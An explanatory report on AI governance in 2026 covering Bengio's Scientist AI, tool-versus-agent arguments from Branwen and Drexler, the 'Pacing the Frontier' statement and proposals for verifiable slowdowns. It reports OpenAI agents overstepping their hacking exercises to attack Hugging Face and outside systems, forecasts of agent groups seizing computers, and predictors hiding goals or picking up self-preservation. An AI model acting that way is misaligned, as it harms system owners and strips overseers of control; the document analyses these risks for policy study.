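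Real mistakes are often not independent. A predictor with no data on a new kind of attack could approve all 20 steps for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues limit their result to a predictor that develops hidden goals. It does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data, deliberate misuse, or questions designed to fool the system. They also accept that a predictor might hold knowledge that it cannot express in words and that nobody could inspect. A guardrail has to deal with all of these problems, so the proof covers only part of what is needed.

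LawZero has so far published mainly theory. The 2026 paper sets out what rewriting sources must achieve but gives no finished program for doing it. In its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero proposes experiments to test the paper's assumptions and says that it is now working on versions that can act. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Patriquin (2026) described LawZero's leaders in mid-July as still hoping to create a safe model. Scientist AI is therefore a serious research programme, but not yet a product that a company could use in place of a language model.

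### When software acts on the predictions

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen quotes Holden Karnofsky on how little separates a tool from an agent. Both work out which action would best serve some purpose. The tool then displays that action, as a map program shows a route, while the agent carries it out.

A short program can make a pure predictor part of an agent without changing the predictor itself. Suppose a debt collector writes 1,000 versions of a letter, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to make the recipient pay, and automatically sends the one with the highest estimate. The predictor still only estimates probabilities, but the whole system now acts to get money, and the most effective letter may contain a lie or a threat.

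Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not cover agents that people build on the predictor. They argue that such an agent's goal would be in ordinary code, which people can read, correct and place behind the guardrail, whereas a language model's goals may be hidden among billions of numbers. This is a real improvement for a careful developer, but it would not restrain somebody who has a copy of the predictor and leaves out the guardrail, so LawZero would have to control who could run it. Under Aguirre's definition, a predictor that anyone could easily turn into an agent would count as autonomous and fall into the third tier.

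*Tools want to become agents* raises the further difficulty that when a person asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to let the tool act, since it is one of the resources available. An honest predictor could give that answer without having any goals of its own, because that plan would be the most likely to succeed. A person would still have to agree to it, but competition gives people a reason to do so.

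### Can tools compete with agents?

Branwen argues that agents will be cheaper and faster than tools. If a program needs nine minutes for a job and a person needs one minute to approve it, removing the person makes the work only about 11 per cent faster. If the program needs only ten seconds and approval still takes a minute, removing the person makes the work seven times as fast. Requiring human approval therefore slows the work by a larger factor as the AI improves.

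The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Branwen writes that by about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to think about a problem. It can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so with enough experience, the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. The argument seems right about performance, but it leaves out the cost of accidents like Knight Capital's.

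Recent progress supports Branwen's view of where development is heading. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index appeared. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that companies are making AI more agent-like because customers want it.

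The index does not compare agents with people who use AI tools, so it cannot show which would win a contract. An agent that scores 41.3 per cent still falls short on about 59 projects in 100, and the client has to check all 100 to find them. But the score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so if tools have an advantage because agents' work needs checking, they may not keep it for long.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, doubts that competition requires a single system that can do everything. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) he proposes many AI services, each with a limited task. In medical research, one could suggest molecules, another could plan experiments, and a third could check their proposals for dangers. People would decide which projects to fund and which treatments to try on patients. Aguirre envisions medicine similarly and accepts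 that cures might come later than with AGI, a delay he calls "a real cost".

Drexler agrees that machines will have the advantage where seconds count, as in missile defence and high-speed trading. He thinks people can keep the larger decisions, because an AI system that could make an excellent decision could also offer a choice of excellent options. This argument is persuasive for decisions that take weeks, but weaker when time is short. Drexler suggests that a leader could then look through the list and make "a quick, gut choice", but someone who cannot judge the options has little control over the result, much like Aguirre's executive who only clicks to approve.

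Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that evolution favoured animals that kept themselves alive, whereas developers keep the models that do useful work. He therefore expects models to act when somebody gives them a task, not to fight for survival. He accepts that they can pick up self-preserving behaviour from human writing or from their training, but he worries more about systems that please people in harmful ways.

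OpenAI's agents are a difficult case for the idea of separate services. Each had its own hacking exercise, yet hundreds of them worked together to attack Hugging Face. Drexler had warned that connected services might start to behave like an agent, and he recommends using diverse, competing systems. Most of OpenAI's agents were copies of one model, so this case does not show that his remedy fails. However, a company that wants to save money will prefer to run many copies of one model.

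Drexler shows that people could organise very capable AI as a set of tools, and Branwen gives good reasons to think that many companies will not. Strict liability could change that. A firm that must pay for all the harm its agent does may keep a person to approve each job, even if the work takes seven times as long. It is less likely to do so if its competitors are in a country without such a rule, or if the worst accident would cost far more than the firm owns. For harm on that scale, Aguirre himself considers liability the wrong instrument and wants regulators to act before anyone builds the system.

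## Plans to slow AI development on purpose

Aguirre would ban companies from building some AI systems. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of those companies made a milder request in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI development, in case the world ever needs them. In the industry, "the frontier" means the most capable current models, and pacing it means controlling how fast they improve.

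### What the employees asked for

The signatories write that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". They see a real risk that AI would then advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Society may need more time, but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow them all down together. They therefore want the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

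The signatories of the 2026 statement want to be able to slow down later, but they are not calling for an immediate pause. The statement contains no date, duration or limit on any model, whereas an open letter of March 2023 asked all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said "they don't want a pause". The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this allowed people who disagree about whether the time to slow down has come to sign the same statement.

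The signatories include Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. A count from the first evening, reprinted by thezvi, had 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 10, 3 and 2 per cent of their staff. A much larger share of the best-known researchers signed. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324 signatories. Elon Musk's xAI was absent.

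OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its research, published in June, had pointed to the same need. OpenAI said the world might one day have to slow the advance of AI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only a week earlier. Experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that bind all of them at once.

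### Research that speeds itself up

Automating AI research means using AI models to build better ones. The models read papers, propose ideas, write training code, run experiments and work out why some fail. If each new model does this work faster than the last, each improvement speeds up the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a model, and each model halves the time needed for the next. The following three take six months, three months and six weeks. If a thorough safety check takes three months, the fourth model will be ready before staff have finished checking the third. Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026) observes that human slowness has so far unintentionally limited the pace of development, because researchers need rest and experiments have to queue.

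By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were already doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Even if the researchers did nothing but check that work, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour of it. But people still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

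The work that people still do also limits the speed-up. If agents did 80 per cent of the research instantly and the rest took people as long as before, research would go only five times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate, and perhaps computing power, to become bottlenecks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries about faster AI progress combined with agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents with the same faults but more ability could seize control of computers across the internet. This forecast is his personal judgement, but his more general point is easier to defend, because a fault that does little damage in a weak system may do a great deal in a strong one.

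### Is AI research already accelerating?

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the details. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. They would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times. Their estimate was 1.4 times when they included models from all developers. They guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

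Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet in an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

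Both findings could be right, since the companies may differ. METR's estimate also covers tasks with clear measures of success, on which progress may be fastest. Google's 88 per cent is weak evidence about speed, because someone who steers ten changes a day instead of writing one is still involved in all of them. Neither finding is easy to check, because Google measured itself and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The evidence supports preparing for rapid acceleration, but it does not show that people have already lost the ability to keep up.

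### Why nobody wants to slow down first

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, can each slow down or race. The table lists A's result first. The numbers are invented and account for both profit and the risk of disaster.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two AI developers each choose whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the AI companies. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It withdrew that promise in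 February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe if others carried on.

Suppose the two developers agree to slow down, and inspectors catch cheating 80 per cent of the time, early enough for the other developer to start racing too. If cheating is caught, both get 1. The cheat therefore gets 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 on average, and the developer that kept its word gets 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

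| With inspection | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0.8, 1.6 |
| A races | 1.6, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to slow down, A now does better by slowing down too. But if A expects B to race, A still does slightly better by racing. Inspection can sustain an agreement, but it doesn't give either side a reason to slow down first. If a government imposed a 2-point penalty on every developer caught racing, slowing down would be the better choice whatever the other developer did.

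The inspectors also have to catch a larger share of cheats when the prize is larger. To make cheating unprofitable, they need to catch only a third of cheats if the prize is 4, but 78 per cent if it is 10. Automated research could raise the prize, because a small lead might grow instead of shrinking.

Competing AI companies may break competition law if they agree to hold back their products, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination will need government support.

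### What a working slowdown would need

An agreement has to include some measure of progress. Caps on training compute don't account for gains from better algorithms, so Pachocki proposed in November to use a model's *loss* as well. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss falls as it gives higher probabilities to the words that come next. Raising the probability of the right word from one in eight to one in four is like narrowing a guess from eight equally likely words to four.

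Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures in reply, but he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company could stay within a loss limit and still make its models much more capable.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. This share is closer to what the signatories fear, but harder to measure objectively. Anthropic's figure, for example, relies on ratings by its own models.

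Next, the parties need a trigger, a result that obliges them to slow down. Pachocki proposes that each company adopt a series of limits and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. It matters who decides that a company has reached a limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic announced only in November, in a securities filing, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and said it based this on what it expected from future models.

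Inspectors would then have to confirm that a company had slowed down. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks. Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job, with its purpose, its user and the hours each chip spent on it. Each company would publish the share of its computing power used to make models more capable, and auditors would check the logs. In the paper's example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent. Dean and Larsen concede that companies could cheat under the basic version of this system, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

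The logs would have to cover all of a company's work, because a rule that slows one model may hardly slow the company. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a model it was preparing for release, because early tests suggested dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power used for models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent in the training runs OpenAI analysed, but increased use by other models offset about 85 per cent of that fall. OpenAI concluded that computing power freed by a restriction will naturally go to other research.

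Small training runs are a further difficulty. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls Kaplan's figures for recent Claude models bad news for agreements that depend on checking computing power. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's most capable models may have needed more computing power than the rest. Full logs could still reveal small runs inside a company that had signed the agreement, but not a run by an unknown developer with a modest number of chips.

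The last requirement is a rule for when to resume development. A fixed delay is easy to verify, but it ends on schedule even if the models are no safer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, prefers to give laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Someone then has to set those standards. A company that sets its own can make them easy, while a standard that nobody can meet amounts to a ban. One OpenAI employee who signed the statement promised to resist "endless unachievable gates".

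### What companies and governments have tried

OpenAI slowed development for a time. On 20 July, after discovering how far its agents had got, it shut down a service used in training and then restored it with tighter limits. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that their safeguards worked. OpenAI's ongoing monitoring also uses computing power equal to about a fifth of what the monitored models use.

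The pause gave staff time to strengthen the research systems and showed that a leading company can stop some training without collapsing, but it did not slow the industry. OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when it had done enough, and GPT-6 Astra was in use by early November.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department invoked export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both returned on 1 July. Officials also got OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A year earlier, the same administration had favoured a hands-off policy as the way to beat China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

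The withdrawal showed that a government can take a powerful model off the market within days. But withdrawing an existing model does not necessarily slow the training of new ones. Nolan reports that officials acted with few rules and little transparency, so other developers could not easily tell what would get their own models withdrawn. An analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

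On 29 September, President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The one-page accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning no court can enforce it. However, it did bring in xAI and mentions possible future laws. Amodei called it only "a start".

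*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September by the lawmakers behind three state laws, described the summer's incidents as a "warning shot" and called for an agreed framework. In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, appealed for a rule that humans keep control of AI. These statements increase the pressure for legislation, but they do not oblige any company to slow down. Burnham's rule would need a test of whether people still had control, and somebody to apply it.

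The most detailed proposal for a law came from Anthropic, an AI company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

### Rivals, incumbents and motives

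Critics of a slowdown argue first that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the lead may pass to developers outside the agreement. Chinese models that anyone can download are already closing the gap, according to Axios. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic". That suspicion is understandable because Amodei wants an agreement with China but also wants to keep the export controls that restrict its supply of advanced chips, so Beijing could see the plan as a way to preserve America's lead.

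The danger of a one-sided slowdown is a reason to negotiate rather than do nothing. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI and signed the statement, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not verify compliance, but the two governments would need a channel like it to deal with suspected breaches.

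A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Huxiu notes that regulation strengthens large firms by raising the cost of entering the market. The effect depends on the rule. Requiring every developer to pay for audits favours the rich ones, while a limit on the most capable models restricts the leaders first and gives others time to catch up.

Slowing AI development could also mean that some patients die before a cure is found, as Amodei's father did a few years before his disease became curable. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If a year's delay reduced the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average, more than AI could save in that year even if it prevented every death. If the delay reduced the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the benefits of faster progress could easily outweigh the added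 safety. Nobody can measure the reduction in risk, and much of the disagreement about slowing down is about how large it would be.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that companies should set the pace of AI development at all. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI's conduct raises similar doubts. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems.

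Bad motives would be a good reason to reject any version of the proposal that relies on trust, though they would not make the proposal itself wrong. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than the agreements it signs. OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators were real concessions, though small compared with the money at stake.

### Would only a halt be enough?

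Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks the statement is too weak. In a commentary that thezvi reprints, he writes that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others at more than 90. If engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, he says, the authorities would close it at once. He also objects to the signatories' hope of using extra time for security measures and oversight, because he expects both to be futile once AI is rapidly improving itself. On that view, building the same system more slowly only postpones the disaster, and people should not build it.

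Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. A halt would delay AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states build the technology first. He also argues that researchers need capable models to study. He writes that trying to solve alignment with the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria, whereas current models show many of the faults that matter. He believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the danger.

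This is a good argument against having stopped in 2023, but a weaker one against stopping now, because researchers could keep studying the models that already exist. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but that leaves the decision to a company with strong incentives to believe that someone can.

Soares's bridge, however, has one authority that can close it. No authority can yet halt AI development everywhere, and if only careful developers stopped, the others would keep racing. A worldwide halt, much like a slowdown, would need inspectors, records of computing power and penalties for cheating. It would be easier to police in one respect, because inspectors who found a large training run would not have to decide whether it was too fast. Governments could start building these tools now and put off choosing between a slowdown and a halt until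 they could enforce either.
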